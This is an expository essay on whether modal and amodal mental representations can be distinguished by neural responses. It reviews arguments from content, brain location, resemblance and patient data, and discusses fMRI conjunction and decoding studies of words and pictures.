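# Modal and Amodal Mental Representation: Telling Them Apart by Neural Responses

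## What modal and amodal representations are

Modal and amodal accounts of mental representation disagree about the form knowledge takes in the brain. On the modal account, thought reuses sensory representations, so thinking about dogs partly reactivates the brain states involved in seeing, hearing and touching them. On the amodal account, thought uses a separate code that isn't tied to any sense. Philosophers have long debated the question, and part of the debate now depends on how neurons respond.

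A person might see a dog, hear a bark from behind a fence, or read the word "dog" on a gate. These stimuli have almost nothing physical in common, yet each brings to mind dogs and much the same knowledge about them, such as that they bite and need walking. The brain may have a single representation of dogs that sight, hearing and reading all activate. Or it may have only linked visual and auditory memories, any of which can call up the rest.

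Some neurons do respond as a single amodal item would. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* (2024) reports a cell in the amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe, that fired more at a picture of a banana, the smell of banana and the written word. This doesn't decide between the accounts, because the cell could be part of a symbol for bananas that has nothing sensory about it, or a junction where memories of how bananas look and smell meet.

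### Content and format

The content of a representation is what it is about, such as dogs or the number three. Its format, which some authors call the vehicle, is the kind of code that holds the content. Machery (2016), in *The amodal brain and the offloading hypothesis*, illustrates the difference with binary and decimal notation. Thirteen is "13" in decimal and "1101" in binary, so the format differs but the content is the same.

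Format still makes a practical difference. Adding a zero to the end of a decimal numeral multiplies the number by ten, while in binary it doubles the number. According to Kaup, Ulrich and colleagues (2023) in *Modal and amodal cognition*, the nature of a cognitive process likewise depends on the format of the representations it works on.

The two camps disagree about the format of concepts. They can agree that the concept of a dog is about dogs. Whether people learn their concepts or are born with them is a separate question, which Machery also sets aside. In *An efficient coding approach to the debate on Grounded Cognition*, Wajnerman Paz (2018) calls format the only substantial difference between the camps.

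Abstract content doesn't require an amodal format (a code that belongs to no sense). The number three has no particular look or sound, but a brain could still represent it visually, with a schematic image of three blobs that it uses for three barks as readily as for three dogs. Sensory content can likewise have an amodal format. Redness is a visual property, but an amodal theorist can represent a red car with a list of slots and values that includes "color = red". That entry is in the same non-sensory code as the entry for the number of wheels.

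"Amodal content" can mean content that is not specific to any one sense, such as number, or content that the brain holds in an amodal format. Evidence that a brain area represents something abstract supports the first reading, but the second needs further argument.

### Unimodal, multimodal, amodal, supramodal

In this literature, a modality is a sense, such as vision, hearing or touch, though some authors add action and emotion. A *unimodal* representation is in the format of one sense, for example a stored trace of how a dog looks. A *multimodal* representation combines information in the formats of several senses, such as the look of the dog and the sound of its bark. Both are modal. An *amodal* representation has a format that belongs to no sense.

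A neural response is *supramodal* if it is the same whichever sense delivers the content. The term is useful because it describes the response and leaves open whether the representation behind it is multimodal or amodal.

Theorists draw the boundary between modal and amodal representations in different places. For Kaup and colleagues, a modal representation may associate the smell of a dog with its sound, but it may not contain any component that merges the two in a modality-unspecific way. On a broader usage, a merged representation is still multimodal as long as its code comes from the senses that feed it. The same neuron could therefore count as modal for one author and amodal for another.

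Loose usage adds to the confusion. Haimovici (2018), in *The Modal—Amodal Distinction in the Debate on Conceptual Format*, recounts an informal survey in which the neuroscientist Alex Martin asked researchers what they meant by "amodal", and they meant "multimodal". She also quotes the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who uses "plurimodal" and "amodal" as equivalents for brain regions where many input routes meet. An "amodal area" in a neuroscience paper may therefore be just an area that several senses can drive.

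"Amodal" has other meanings too. Spence and Di Stefano (2024), in *What, if anything, can be considered an amodal sensory dimension?*, found that developmental psychologists alone use it in at least three ways: for physical properties that more than one sense can pick up, such as shape; for qualities that supposedly occur in every sense, such as intensity; and for categories such as number and rhythm. They see no convincing evidence for amodal *sensory* qualities and think the term is better used for abstract thought.

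Vision scientists use "amodal completion" for the perception of an object's hidden part, such as the middle of a dog standing behind a tree. The usage goes back to work by Michotte and Burke. *Amodal Completion Revisited* (2020) explains that the "amodal" parts are those that a viewer takes to be real although no colour marks them in the visual field. Perceiving them is still a visual process, and Spence and Di Stefano note that it shows up even in primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision. Amodal completion is therefore not evidence for an amodal format.

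### Re-enactment or translation

The best-known modern version of the modal account comes from the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's *Perceptual symbol systems* (1999). On this account, when someone perceives a dog, for instance, neurons in sensory areas fire in a pattern that registers its shape, colour and sound. Attention selects some components of the pattern, and neurons in nearby association areas, which receive signals from the sensory areas, store them. Later, with no dog around, the association areas send signals back that reactivate part of the original sensory pattern, and this reactivation is the thought of a dog.

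Barsalou's stored components are schematic, such as the memory of a purr apart from any complete experience of a cat. As memories of the same component accumulate, they form what he calls a simulator, which can produce endless different simulations of the same thing. A person who applies the dog simulator to the animal in front of them has represented something like the proposition that this is a dog. In *Grounding conceptual knowledge in modality-specific systems*, Barsalou, Simmons and colleagues (2003) stress that the reactivation is never complete and may often be unconscious, so the theory doesn't require mental pictures that a thinker could inspect.

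The amodal account became dominant after the cognitive revolution of the mid-twentieth century, when logic and programming languages gave psychologists new models of what a representation could be. Its classic sources are Jerry Fodor's 1975 work on a "language of thought" and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1984 work. On the amodal account, perception starts as it does on Barsalou's, but the brain then redescribes the sensory state in a separate code, a step called transduction. Memory, language and reasoning operate on this redescription.

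Barsalou compares the resulting symbols to words. The word "chair" doesn't resemble a chair, and the words "blue" and "green" are no more alike than "blue" and "red", although the colour blue is closer to green than to red. The theory benefits from such symbols because they can be freely recombined. The same three symbols can make up the thought that the dog bit the man or that the man bit the dog, and the symbol for dog can stand for dogs in general or for a particular dog.

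Barsalou accepts that any theory of concepts must account for these abilities, and claims that simulators can provide them. If he is right, a second, amodal code seems redundant. He adds that nobody has explained how transduction works, or how a symbol that doesn't resemble dogs can be about them. Haimovici weakens this last objection by pointing out that a symbol can be arbitrary in form and still have a systematic relation, such as a causal one, to what it stands for.

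Each side has evidence that it thinks the other would struggle to explain. Barsalou and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged whether an object has a given property. Participants were quicker to confirm that a blender can be loud if they had just confirmed that leaves rustle than if they had just confirmed that cranberries are tart. Switching from taste to hearing slowed them down, which would be surprising if both judgments used a single code that is not tied to any sense.

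Machery replies to findings of this kind with the offloading hypothesis, which holds that concepts are amodal but that people often use their perceptual and motor systems to solve a task when that is efficient. This hypothesis accommodates the result, but Barsalou's camp can fairly object that it does so after the fact, and that a flexible enough amodal theory can accommodate any result.

Machery supports the amodal view with evidence from semantic dementia, a disease that destroys tissue around the front of the temporal lobes. He argues that if knowledge of dogs were spread over the sensory systems, local damage should remove one kind of feature, such as how things look, from all concepts at once. Instead, patients lose all their knowledge of particular concepts, such as how a dog looks, sounds and feels. A modalist can answer that the disease damages the area from which the brain reactivates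 sensory traces, which would also cause loss across the senses.

That answer is open to objections that Machery raises against a similar answer about number. He argues that the modal theory loses its simplicity if it relies on multimodal systems that mimic amodal ones, and that its defenders have not said how anyone could tell such systems from amodal ones.

### Mixed views

Most accounts now allow for both formats, according to Kaup and colleagues. In their example of a hybrid, one component of the concept of a dog lists the typical attributes of dogs in symbols, and another consists of traces of past sensory experience. The philosopher Guy Dove has defended a pluralist view in which some concepts are perceptual and others amodal, depending on the subject matter.

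Kaup and colleagues also doubt that representations fall into just two categories. They place them on two axes, one running from analog to symbolic and the other from modality-specific to modality-general. A typical modal representation is analog and specific to one sense, while a typical amodal one is symbolic and modality-general. The other two combinations also occur. For example, the visuospatial sketchpad, a short-term store that psychologists posit for spatial information, seems to be analog even though it combines vision and touch.

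Quilty-Dunn argues in *Perceptual Pluralism* that perception itself produces several kinds of representation, although the phrase "the format of the senses" suggests that each sense has only one. If Quilty-Dunn is right, showing that a concept shares a format with something in the visual system may settle less than it appears to.

### What the recordings measure

Behavioural results are compatible with both accounts, which is much of the reason for looking at neurons. The obvious test is whether one neuron responds to input from several senses. Barsalou has objected that modal structures can do this too. In *Using neural response properties to draw the distinction* (2019), Wajnerman Paz replies by proposing to look at whether the responses are stable.

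A neuron sends signals as brief electrical pulses called spikes. Its *firing rate* is the number of spikes per second, and experimenters say that the neuron responds to a stimulus when this rate departs from its usual level. Its *receptive field* is the region, such as a patch of the visual scene or of the skin, where a stimulus can change the rate. Its *tuning* is how the rate varies with a feature of the stimulus. For example, a neuron in visual cortex may fire most for a vertical bar and progressively less as the bar tilts.

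*Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* (Rey, Gori and colleagues, 2020) notes that graded responses like this are found throughout the neocortex, especially in its visual areas. Cells in the medial temporal lobe, which contains the amygdala and the hippocampus, can be far more selective. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a case from Quian Quiroga and colleagues in which a neuron in the hippocampus responded to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. It also responded, less strongly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg.

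Single-cell recording captures individual spikes, so it can show that the same neuron responds to both a picture and a sound. But the method requires electrodes inside the brain, so most of the data come from animals. The human data come largely from epilepsy patients, and *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers record from electrodes that doctors have implanted for clinical reasons.

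The sample of stimuli is also small. Of 314 neurons that responded to exactly one picture in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026), 86 also responded to the written name of what the picture showed. But any of the silent cells might also have responded to both a picture and its name if the experimenters had shown the right ones.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain of a healthy volunteer, but it measures blood oxygen, which changes when nearby neurons become active. This change takes about three to six seconds, whereas a spike takes milliseconds. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called *voxels*. A voxel of 1 to 1.5 cubic millimetres contains roughly 16,000 to 24,000 neurons, based on figures in *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* (2025).

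This averaging is a serious problem for determining a representation's format. A voxel of 20,000 neurons that responds equally to the sight and the sound of a dog might contain two unimodal populations. Half of the neurons would add ten spikes per second for the sight and nothing for the sound, while the other half would do the reverse. Alternatively, every neuron might respond to both senses, adding five spikes per second for either. The total is 100,000 extra spikes per second in both cases, so a signal that followed the total would be identical. *The Importance of Considering Model Choices When Interpreting Results in Computational Neuroimaging* (2019) makes the general point that different changes in single cells can produce the same change in a voxel, so voxel data alone can't show how individual cells are tuned.

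One way to get more out of the signal is adaptation. The response to a stimulus usually shrinks with repetition, so an experimenter can repeat a stimulus, change one aspect of it and see whether the response recovers. If it does, the neurons are presumably sensitive to the change. Logothetis (2008), in *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI*, warns that an area can show this effect only because it receives input from another area that does, even if its own neurons aren't sensitive to the change.

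Another is the *decoder*, a statistical classifier that learns to identify which stimulus or task produced a pattern of activity across many voxels or recorded neurons. Decoders often detect differences that a voxel-by-voxel comparison misses. Logothetis cautions that two distinguishable patterns of voxels need not come from two distinct populations of neurons.

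## Why content, brain location and resemblance do not settle the format

Descartes, Hume and the psychologists who studied consciousness around 1900 took perceptions and thoughts to be conscious, so they could compare the two by introspection. Machery points out that this no longer works, because defenders of both modal and amodal representations now accept that much perceiving and thinking is unconscious. Theorists have therefore looked for other criteria for telling the two apart.

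The examples of the three blobs and the red car show that content does not settle format, so we cannot simply assume that sensory content has a sensory format and abstract content an amodal one. Some modal theorists also adopt a causal theory of content, on which a representation is about whatever reliably causes it. On that theory, an image of polling booths could be about democracy. Machery objects that such images are too coarse, since the same polling booths would suit many other abstract concepts. In the discussion below his blog post *Neo-Empiricism*, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf adds that these proposals show only how an abstract concept could be perceptual, often without evidence that people use the images. Both objections are fair, but they count against particular images and do not show that abstract content needs an amodal format.

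### Location

The philosopher Jesse Prinz proposed in 2002 that a representation is perceptual if it occurs in a perceptual system. To avoid circularity, he needs a definition of perceptual systems that doesn't mention perceptual representations. According to *Concept empiricism and the vehicles of thought* (Weiskopf, 2007), Prinz defines a sense as a "dedicated input system", which has the function of receiving input from outside the brain, responds to its own kind of physical magnitude, such as light, and has its own neural pathway. For Prinz, concepts are representations from these systems, or stored copies of them, that a person can also activate from within, for example to think of a dog when none is around.

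Inferring format from brain location works for primary visual cortex, which everyone counts as visual, but it's much less clear further along the pathway. Machery asks whether the temporal poles, the front tips of the temporal lobes, belong to the visual system, and whether the frontal cortex belongs to any perceptual system. He still accepts activity in undisputed sensory areas as evidence of perceptual representation, but modal and amodal theorists disagree mostly about the other areas.

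Neurons that respond to several senses are a further problem for Prinz, who counts them as modal. Machery argues that Prinz can't do this and also hold that location makes a representation perceptual, because these neurons lie beyond the pathway of any one sense. Prinz can answer that such neurons belong to several senses at once and pass information between those senses. Weiskopf finds this plausible for a simple interface, but not for the large multimodal regions of prefrontal cortex.

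The disputed areas include what the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio called convergence zones, groups of neurons that, like the association areas in Barsalou's theory, can reactivate earlier sensory patterns. Prinz concedes that convergence zones may be amodal, but says that they only start and coordinate activity in sensory areas, and that this sensory activity is the thought. Weiskopf replies that this assumes what Prinz needs to show. When someone works out what shape a German shepherd's ears are, a convergence zone and a visual memory are both active, and the person can activate both without an outside stimulus. Prinz therefore needs a reason to count only the visual memory as part of the thought.

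Damasio suggested that convergence zones record which features go together, something the sensory areas may be unable to do. Suppose that the neurons for red, round, blue and square are all active. The person could be thinking of a red ball and a blue box, or of a blue ball and a red box. If Damasio is right, part of the thought's structure is in the convergence zones, although Weiskopf calls this interpretation highly conjectural.

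Even if researchers agreed on which brain systems are perceptual, that wouldn't settle the format. Thinking about the yellow of a banana can activate regions in the brain's pathway for seeing colour, and modal theorists infer that the thought reuses vision. The neuroscientists Anna Leshinskaya and Alfonso Caramazza reply that a region's location doesn't show what kind of representation it contains. The region might hold an amodal description of colour that is stored near the neurons for seeing colour. Alex Martin is more sympathetic to the modal side, and his GRAPES framework grounds concepts in the systems for action, perception and emotion. Yet he agrees that location leaves the format open, and he doubts that the question has practical significance until someone has a procedure for determining the format of a neural code.

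Barsalou (2016), in *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends*, answers that his theory was always about the reuse of sensory systems, whatever their format. He also notes that Leshinskaya and Caramazza break their own rule when they describe such regions as amodal, because if location can't show that a code is modal, it can't show that a code is amodal either.

Barsalou has an argument from location to format. The regions of a sensory pathway probably evolved for particular computations, and the types and layering of their cells differ between the senses, so a thought that uses such a region would probably take on a modality-specific character. This presumption is reasonable, but it depends on knowing which computations a given arrangement of cells allows, which he regards as still to be worked out. He also suspects that the answer will have little to do with the dispute over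 formats.

Even if concepts and perceptions shared a format, it would not follow that concepts are modal. In the discussion of *The Amodal Brain*, a 2017 talk by Machery, a commenter notes that Pylyshyn seems to think perception and thought both use a single language-like code. Machery divides the camps by whether concepts and perceptions have the same format, which would make Pylyshyn, one of the founders of the amodal view, a modal theorist. The commenter suggests asking instead whether a format is proprietary to perception, meaning that it originates there or has a structure specific to it. Machery concedes that Pylyshyn's position is coherent and that it challenges how he frames the debate. But he finds a single code hard to believe in, because people don't seem able to combine the elements of early vision with high-level concepts in one thought.

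### Resemblance

Barsalou's 1999 theory suggests resemblance as another test, because it describes perceptual symbols as "analogical", in contrast to arbitrary symbols such as words. Machery takes this to mean that some property of the representation has the same structure as what it represents. For example, the column in a mercury thermometer gets taller as the temperature rises, while the word "hot" has no feature that increases with temperature.

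Many things unrelated to perception pass the resemblance test. An analogue computer may represent the speed of a falling object with a voltage that rises as the speed does, but that doesn't mean it perceives anything. Many researchers also class the brain's system for estimating number as amodal, although its representations are analogue. Prinz himself gives two counterexamples. Wittgenstein suggested that a true sentence shares the structure of the fact it states. And a language of thought that was completely cut off from the senses could still match the world item by item.

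The test may also exclude representations that are perceptual. Whether perception uses only analogue representations is an open empirical question, and the notion of an analogue representation is hard to apply outside vision. The top half of a photograph of a dog shows the top half of the dog, but it's unclear what half of a smell would be. An orderly range of qualities doesn't need an analogue code either. Colours vary smoothly along a few dimensions, but a computer can store a colour's position on each as a string of digits.

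Haimovici points out that Barsalou proposed a slightly different test. Barsalou wrote that the structure of a perceptual symbol corresponds to the perceptual *state* that produced it, which is a brain state, and he explicitly allowed that some modal representations might not resemble the physical world. The counterexamples then don't apply, since the voltage in an analogue computer doesn't come from a perceptual state. Haimovici thinks Barsalou's test gives a necessary and sufficient condition for being modal.

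Resemblance is still hard to apply as a test. Weiskopf argues that a copy of a perception must come from the original, have the same content and be similar enough in form. A rough sketch of a treasure map is a copy of the map, but written directions to the treasure aren't, even if they lead to the same spot. He applies this to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes and contains a map of where sounds come from. Primary auditory cortex also contains a map, but it's arranged by sound frequency. The map in the colliculus therefore isn't a copy of the one in auditory cortex, although both deal with sound.

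A modal theorist could look for the original at another stage of hearing, but the result would then depend on which stages count as perceptual. Machery raised the same boundary problem against Prinz. Haimovici likewise concludes that the better version of the resemblance test largely reduces to a test of location.

### Does thought depend on the senses?

Another approach is to ask whether people can think without their sensory and motor systems. The cognitive scientist Bradford Mahon has argued that this question poses a dilemma for grounded theories such as Barsalou's. On a strong version of these theories, the concept of a hammer consists of the sensory and motor states involved in seeing and using one, so someone who can no longer use a hammer should have trouble recognising one.

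The patient data don't fit this. Negri and colleagues found that some people with apraxia, a disorder of skilled action, could recognise certain objects they couldn't use, while others showed the reverse. Vannuscorps and colleagues described a patient whose sensorimotor regions were wasting away. The patient kept getting worse at producing actions but still performed normally on tests of action concepts.

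On a weak version of grounding, thinking of a hammer merely tends to activate motor areas. Mahon can accept this because he and Caramazza hold that the concept itself is amodal and that activity may spread from it to the sensory and motor systems, a view they call grounding by interaction. In Mahon's words, the mind needs "something like a clutch" that lets thinking continue without engaging representations of the body and the world.

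The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because there are positions between the two versions. Weiskopf distinguishes four claims: that all thoughts consist entirely of perceptual representations, that all thoughts consist partly of them, that some thoughts consist entirely of them, and that some thoughts consist partly of them. Patients who can recognise a hammer but not use it are strong evidence against the first claim. They are much weaker evidence against the others, since a concept of a hammer could lose its motor part and keep its visual part.

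Barsalou takes a position in this middle ground. He says that no contributor to the journal issue he was reviewing reduces concepts to sensory and motor states. In his view, thinking partly reuses the sensory systems, so serious damage to one of them should change thinking in some way. Showing this would require sensitive tests that also rule out compensation. For example, a patient who has lost motor knowledge might rely on visual memories of movement instead.

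Experiments that disrupt a healthy brain avoid some of this difficulty. Repetto and colleagues found that magnetic stimulation over the hand area of motor cortex slowed people's responses to verbs for hand actions, which suggests that motor cortex plays a causal role in understanding those verbs. But an amodal theorist can say that the stimulation disrupted a system that normally exchanges signals with the concept, which could also slow responses.

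### Indirect markers

Machery thinks the debate can progress without a definition of perceptual format. He suggests checking whether several fallible signs agree. One sign is interference. If a concept includes the motor representation of pushing something away, people should find it harder to apply the concept while pulling something towards themselves. Another is slower responses when people switch between senses, as in the experiment with blenders and cranberries. If neither effect appears, that is some evidence for an amodal code.

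In a brain imaging study, Bedny and colleagues found no difference in how a visual area that processes motion responded to words that had more or less to do with motion. In a later study, such words produced very similar activity in sighted people and in people blind from birth. That would be surprising if understanding the words meant re-enacting the sight of movement, because people blind from birth have never seen movement.

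By contrast, Saygin and colleagues found more activity in visual motion areas for the sentence "The wild horse crossed the barren field" than for similar sentences in which a hiking trail crossed the field. The verb is the same, but only the horse moves. Barsalou concludes that no feature of a concept is active in every context. This explains the mixed results, but it also means that finding no sensory activity in a given task hardly counts against his theory.

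Barsalou also criticises the inference from double dissociations, in which some patients lose an ability while keeping a related concept and others show the opposite pattern. A patient who keeps the concept might be relying on another sense or on associations between words. The damage might also affect some convergence zones and spare others, which could produce many combinations of losses. More generally, he objects that his opponents treat each failed prediction of a grounded theory as support for amodal symbols, without direct evidence that the symbols exist. He calls amodal concepts "black holes in conceptual space" because their defenders describe them only as different from perceptual representations. He has a point, since a purely negative description makes it hard to derive any prediction that a modal theory couldn't also make.

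Patients with semantic dementia, who have damage around the temporal poles, lose whole concepts. Pobric and colleagues produced a mild, temporary version of this by magnetically stimulating the temporal poles, which made people less efficient at tasks that involve meaning but didn't affect perceptual tasks. So the area matters for concepts, but defenders of modal representation can reply to both findings that it only reactivates sensory traces.

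Machery makes a similar move in the opposite direction with his offloading hypothesis, which treats the sensory activity as a mere aid to amodal thought. He suggests that people may offload because their concepts lack the perceptual detail a task requires, or because a perceptual shortcut is quicker. For example, Landy and Goldstone found that people use simple visual cues when they solve equations. These shortcuts usually give the right answer because of how people normally write equations.

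Haimovici objects to both moves on the same grounds. Machery elsewhere defines a concept as a body of knowledge that people use by default in higher cognition. By that definition, a perceptual routine that people use by default is at least part of the concept. Similarly, if an area in the temporal lobe integrates what someone knows about dogs and guides the retrieval of that knowledge, a modal theorist needs a reason to exclude the area from the concept of a dog. Haimovici's objection is much stronger if offloading is automatic rather than strategic, which Machery leaves open.

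### The mimicry problem

Behavioural evidence can be hard to interpret because experiments test a representation only together with the processes that use it. The psychologist John Anderson proved in 1978 that for any combination of representation and processes, there is another combination, with a different representation, that produces the same behaviour.

Suppose a theory encodes a stimulus, transforms the result and reads out a response. Suppose also that a rule translates every representation in the theory's format into a second format, without giving two of them the same translation. A rival theory can encode the stimulus directly in the second format, producing the translation of the original encoding. Its transformation has the same effect as translating back, applying the original transformation and translating again. Its read-out has the same effect as translating back and applying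 the original read-out. The translations cancel, so the two theories give the same response to every stimulus.

Reaction times don't necessarily settle the format either. People take longer to judge whether two drawings show the same shape when the angle between them is larger. A modal theorist can say that people rotate a mental image through the angles in between. An amodal theorist can say that people store the angle as a number and reduce it one degree at a time, which also takes longer for larger angles. Switching costs could have a similar amodal explanation if the symbols for tastes and sounds are in separate lists and changing lists takes time.

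Researchers usually choose between the rival theories by comparing their simplicity and plausibility. For example, an amodal process that reduces an angle one degree at a time seems designed to imitate a moving image. But people disagree about what is plausible, and Machery argues that the theories make different predictions only when they are developed into specific models with their processes spelled out. Neural recordings could add evidence about the steps between stimulus and response, but they would help settle the format only if modal and amodal models predicted different recordings.

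### A matter of degree

The philosopher Christian Michel thinks the division into modal and amodal representations is the problem. His proposal uses predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. In his model, a concept is a network of units in a hierarchy that runs from detailed sensory features at the bottom to highly compressed information at the top. How much of the network becomes active depends on the context.

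Someone who checks whether "all dogs are mammals" follows from two other sentences may activate little more than the top unit for dogs. Someone who tries to remember how their own dog looked when wet will activate units much further down. Michel would say that both people use the same concept, the first in a nearly amodal way and the second in a modal way. On the modal reading of his model, which he prefers, a fully amodal thought is only a limit that the brain approaches as processing gets shallower.

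This describes well how the use of a concept can vary, and it accounts for much of the mixed evidence about sensory activity. It's less convincing as an account of format. If someone keeps reducing the resolution of a photograph of a dog, the photograph becomes more schematic but never turns into the word "dog". Similarly, information can become more compressed towards the top of the hierarchy without losing its sensory format, and a top unit with an arbitrary code would differ in kind from the units below it. Michel's model leaves room for this difference because it allows arbitrary linguistic labels at the top.

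Suppose a cell in the temporal pole fires when a person sees a dog and when the person hears one bark. A neural criterion would improve on the older ones if it let us classify this cell without first deciding whether the temporal pole belongs to the visual system. It would have to use the way the cell's firing varies to distinguish a code that merges the formats of sight and hearing from one that uses neither format, since either kind of code could include a cell that is active whenever the person thinks of dogs.

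## Responding to more than one sense

The simplest neural criterion classifies a brain structure as modal if only one sense can deliver the content it carries, and as amodal if it carries the same content whichever sense delivers it. A cell that responds to the sight of a dog but not to barking would be visual, and a cell that responds equally to both would be amodal. This criterion avoids the boundary problem that the location test faced.

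The pluralist Guy Dove counts representations as "amodal by definition" if natural selection shaped the mechanism containing them to handle input from several senses. This definition would include representations in the superior colliculus, which combines sight and sound to direct the eyes, although few researchers would look for concepts there. It also leaves no room for multimodal representations, because a structure that combined the look of a dog with its bark would be amodal just for having two kinds of input.

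Language causes another difficulty. People can think of red when they see it, hear the word or read it. If words count as a separate route of input, every named concept responds to several routes, and even the concept of red would count as amodal. Modal theorists never denied that a word can call up a concept. The criterion is therefore useful only if it applies to particular brain structures and not to whole concepts.

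### Conjunction analysis

In brain imaging, the usual way to apply the criterion is conjunction analysis, which Barsalou breaks down into four steps:

1. The experimenters choose two cues for the same concept that differ in their sensory properties, such as the spoken word "dog" and a photograph of a dog.
2. They present each cue to people in a scanner and map the voxels that carry information about the concept. This gives one map for words and one for pictures.
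3. They keep only the voxels that appear in both maps. A common method is to take the weaker of a voxel's two results and check whether it passes the statistical threshold on its own, so that a strong response to pictures can't make up for a missing response to words.
4. They conclude that the remaining voxels contain amodal symbols.

The result depends on what counts as carrying information in the second step. An area might be active for both words and pictures because it helps people retrieve knowledge or choose an answer. Fairhall and Caramazza (2013), in *Brain Regions That Represent Amodal Conceptual Knowledge*, therefore required an area to distinguish between kinds of objects as well as respond to both words and pictures.

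The researchers scanned 20 Italian speakers who saw 32 objects from each of five categories (fruit, tools, clothes, mammals and birds), first as written words and later as pictures. The participants rated how typical each object was of its category, such as how typical an apple or a coconut is of fruit. The researchers then trained a decoder to distinguish two categories using brain activity for words and tested it on activity for pictures, and vice versa. This test is stricter than checking whether two activity maps overlap, because the pattern of activity itself has to carry over between words and pictures.

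The decoder succeeded in six regions, mostly in the left hemisphere. Guessing would have given 50%.

| Region | Decoder accuracy | Did similar categories have similar patterns? |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior middle and inferior temporal gyri (side of the temporal lobe, towards the back) | 63.1% | Yes |
| Angular gyrus (parietal lobe) | 63.1% | No |
| Precuneus and posterior cingulate (inner surface of the hemisphere) | 62.4% | Yes |
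| Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex | 61.0% | No |
| Lateral prefrontal cortex | 60.1% | No |
| Ventral temporal cortex (underside of the temporal lobe) | 58.8% | No |

These accuracies are modest, and probably a little flattering, since the regions are the ones where the decoder did best.

The last column of the table comes from a second test. Fairhall and Caramazza used WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, to measure how close the categories are in meaning. Mammals are closer to birds than to tools, for instance. They then checked whether the decoder confused categories that are close in meaning more often than distant ones, and found that it did in only two regions. They consider these two the best candidates for amodal knowledge of objects. They suggest that the two prefrontal regions may instead help people select the knowledge a task requires.

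Devereux, Clarke and colleagues, in *Representational Similarity Analysis Reveals Commonalities and Differences in the Semantic Processing* (2013), compared the patterns more directly. They scanned 14 people who named the categories of 60 objects, again shown as written words and then as pictures. For each small patch of brain, they calculated how much the activity differed between the objects in each of the 1,770 possible pairs, separately for words and pictures.

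Several areas reflected the categories for both words and pictures, including the posterior middle temporal gyrus, the angular gyrus and the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe. A conjunction analysis would have identified all of them as common to both cues. But when Devereux and colleagues correlated the differences for words with the differences for pictures, the correlation was significant in the intraparietal sulcus (0.207) and not in the posterior middle temporal gyrus (0.078). Responses in the posterior middle temporal gyrus separated animals from tools for both cues, but the finer relations among the 60 objects were not detectably the same. The researchers conclude that a region's involvement in both word and picture processing is not enough to assign it to a common amodal system.

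This seems to contradict Fairhall and Caramazza, whose best candidates included the posterior middle temporal gyrus. But the two teams may not have measured the same tissue, because the peaks they report in this part of the brain are about two centimetres apart. Devereux and colleagues place theirs in an area known for its response to tools, while Fairhall and Caramazza found theirs further forward than the classic tool area.

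Neither experiment tests the input criterion as Dove states it, because the two "modalities" in these studies, written words and pictures, are both visual. The comparison is still useful, since the written word "dog" looks nothing like a dog, but it doesn't show that the regions would respond the same way to barking.

### Two cues, one visual memory

Barsalou objects to the fourth step. When someone sees a still photograph of a dog, recognising the animal may bring back a memory of how dogs move, which would activate areas that process visual motion. Reading the word "dog" may call up the same memory in the same person and activate the same areas. These areas would then carry information about dogs for both cues and appear in both maps. A conjunction analysis would label them amodal, although they contain only visual information about movement.

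The objection is that a response's format need not match the sense that received the cue. This is a particular problem for amodal theorists because the re-enactment theory predicts the overlap. If thinking about dogs reactivates visual memories, then any cue that makes people think about dogs should activate some of the same visual areas. According to Barsalou, researchers who use conjunction analysis typically don't consider this possibility, so they don't check whether the shared areas process information from one sense.

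As a related precaution, both teams showed the words before the pictures. Devereux and colleagues explain that this made people less likely to picture the object when they read its name. The order stops participants from remembering the experiment's photographs as they read, but they can still remember dogs they have seen elsewhere.

Barsalou's example also fits one of the regions well. Devereux and colleagues note that the posterior middle temporal gyrus may be critical for knowledge about how objects move. Fairhall and Caramazza repeated their analysis without tools, and the region still distinguished the other four categories. This rules out a simple preference for tools but not a code for movement, since mammals and birds move by themselves and fruit and clothes don't. The match with WordNet doesn't rule out a code for movement either, because mammals and birds are close in meaning and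 also move more alike than an animal and a hat do.

The similar responses of blind and sighted people to motion words are some evidence against a purely visual explanation. Fairhall and Caramazza also found that, among visual areas outside their six regions, those that best distinguished categories of pictures tended to be worse at distinguishing categories of words. If words simply re-created the visual response to pictures, we would expect the areas that did better with pictures to do better with words too. But Barsalou's theory only requires words to reactivate part of that response, perhaps in areas beyond those that analyse the picture.

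Conjunctions can also pick up signals that have little to do with concepts. *Identifying Object Categories from Event-Related EEG* (2010) describes a classifier that learned object categories from electrical activity on the scalp and transferred between pictures and other kinds of input. Most of the useful signal came from the back of the head, over visual cortex. The researchers had hoped for amodal patterns, and they suspect the picture trials biased the classifier towards visual ones.

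### Modal structures that respond to several senses

The precuneus is harder to explain as a store of visual memories. But even a region that isn't tied to one sense could be modal, because at least two kinds of multimodal structure would respond in the same way to a sight, a sound and a word.

One possible explanation for responses to more than one sense is the distributed cell assembly, an idea that goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb. Connections between neurons get stronger when the neurons are active together. A child who often sees a dog while it barks will strengthen the links between some neurons in visual areas and some in auditory areas. Eventually, activity in some of these neurons is enough to activate the rest, so barking makes the visual neurons fire and the sight of a dog makes the auditory neurons fire.

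The assembly as a whole carries the same content whichever sense activates it, so it meets the input criterion. Yet it consists only of visual and auditory neurons and the connections between them. The cue might affect the order in which the neurons fire, with the auditory ones firing first after a bark, but fMRI is too slow to show this.

The other is the conjunctive cell, which responds to a particular combination of inputs. It might receive signals from neurons for the shape of a dog and from neurons for barking, and respond to either one but more strongly to both. Damasio's convergence zones would consist of such cells, and the amygdala cell that responded to the sight, smell and name of a banana could be one.

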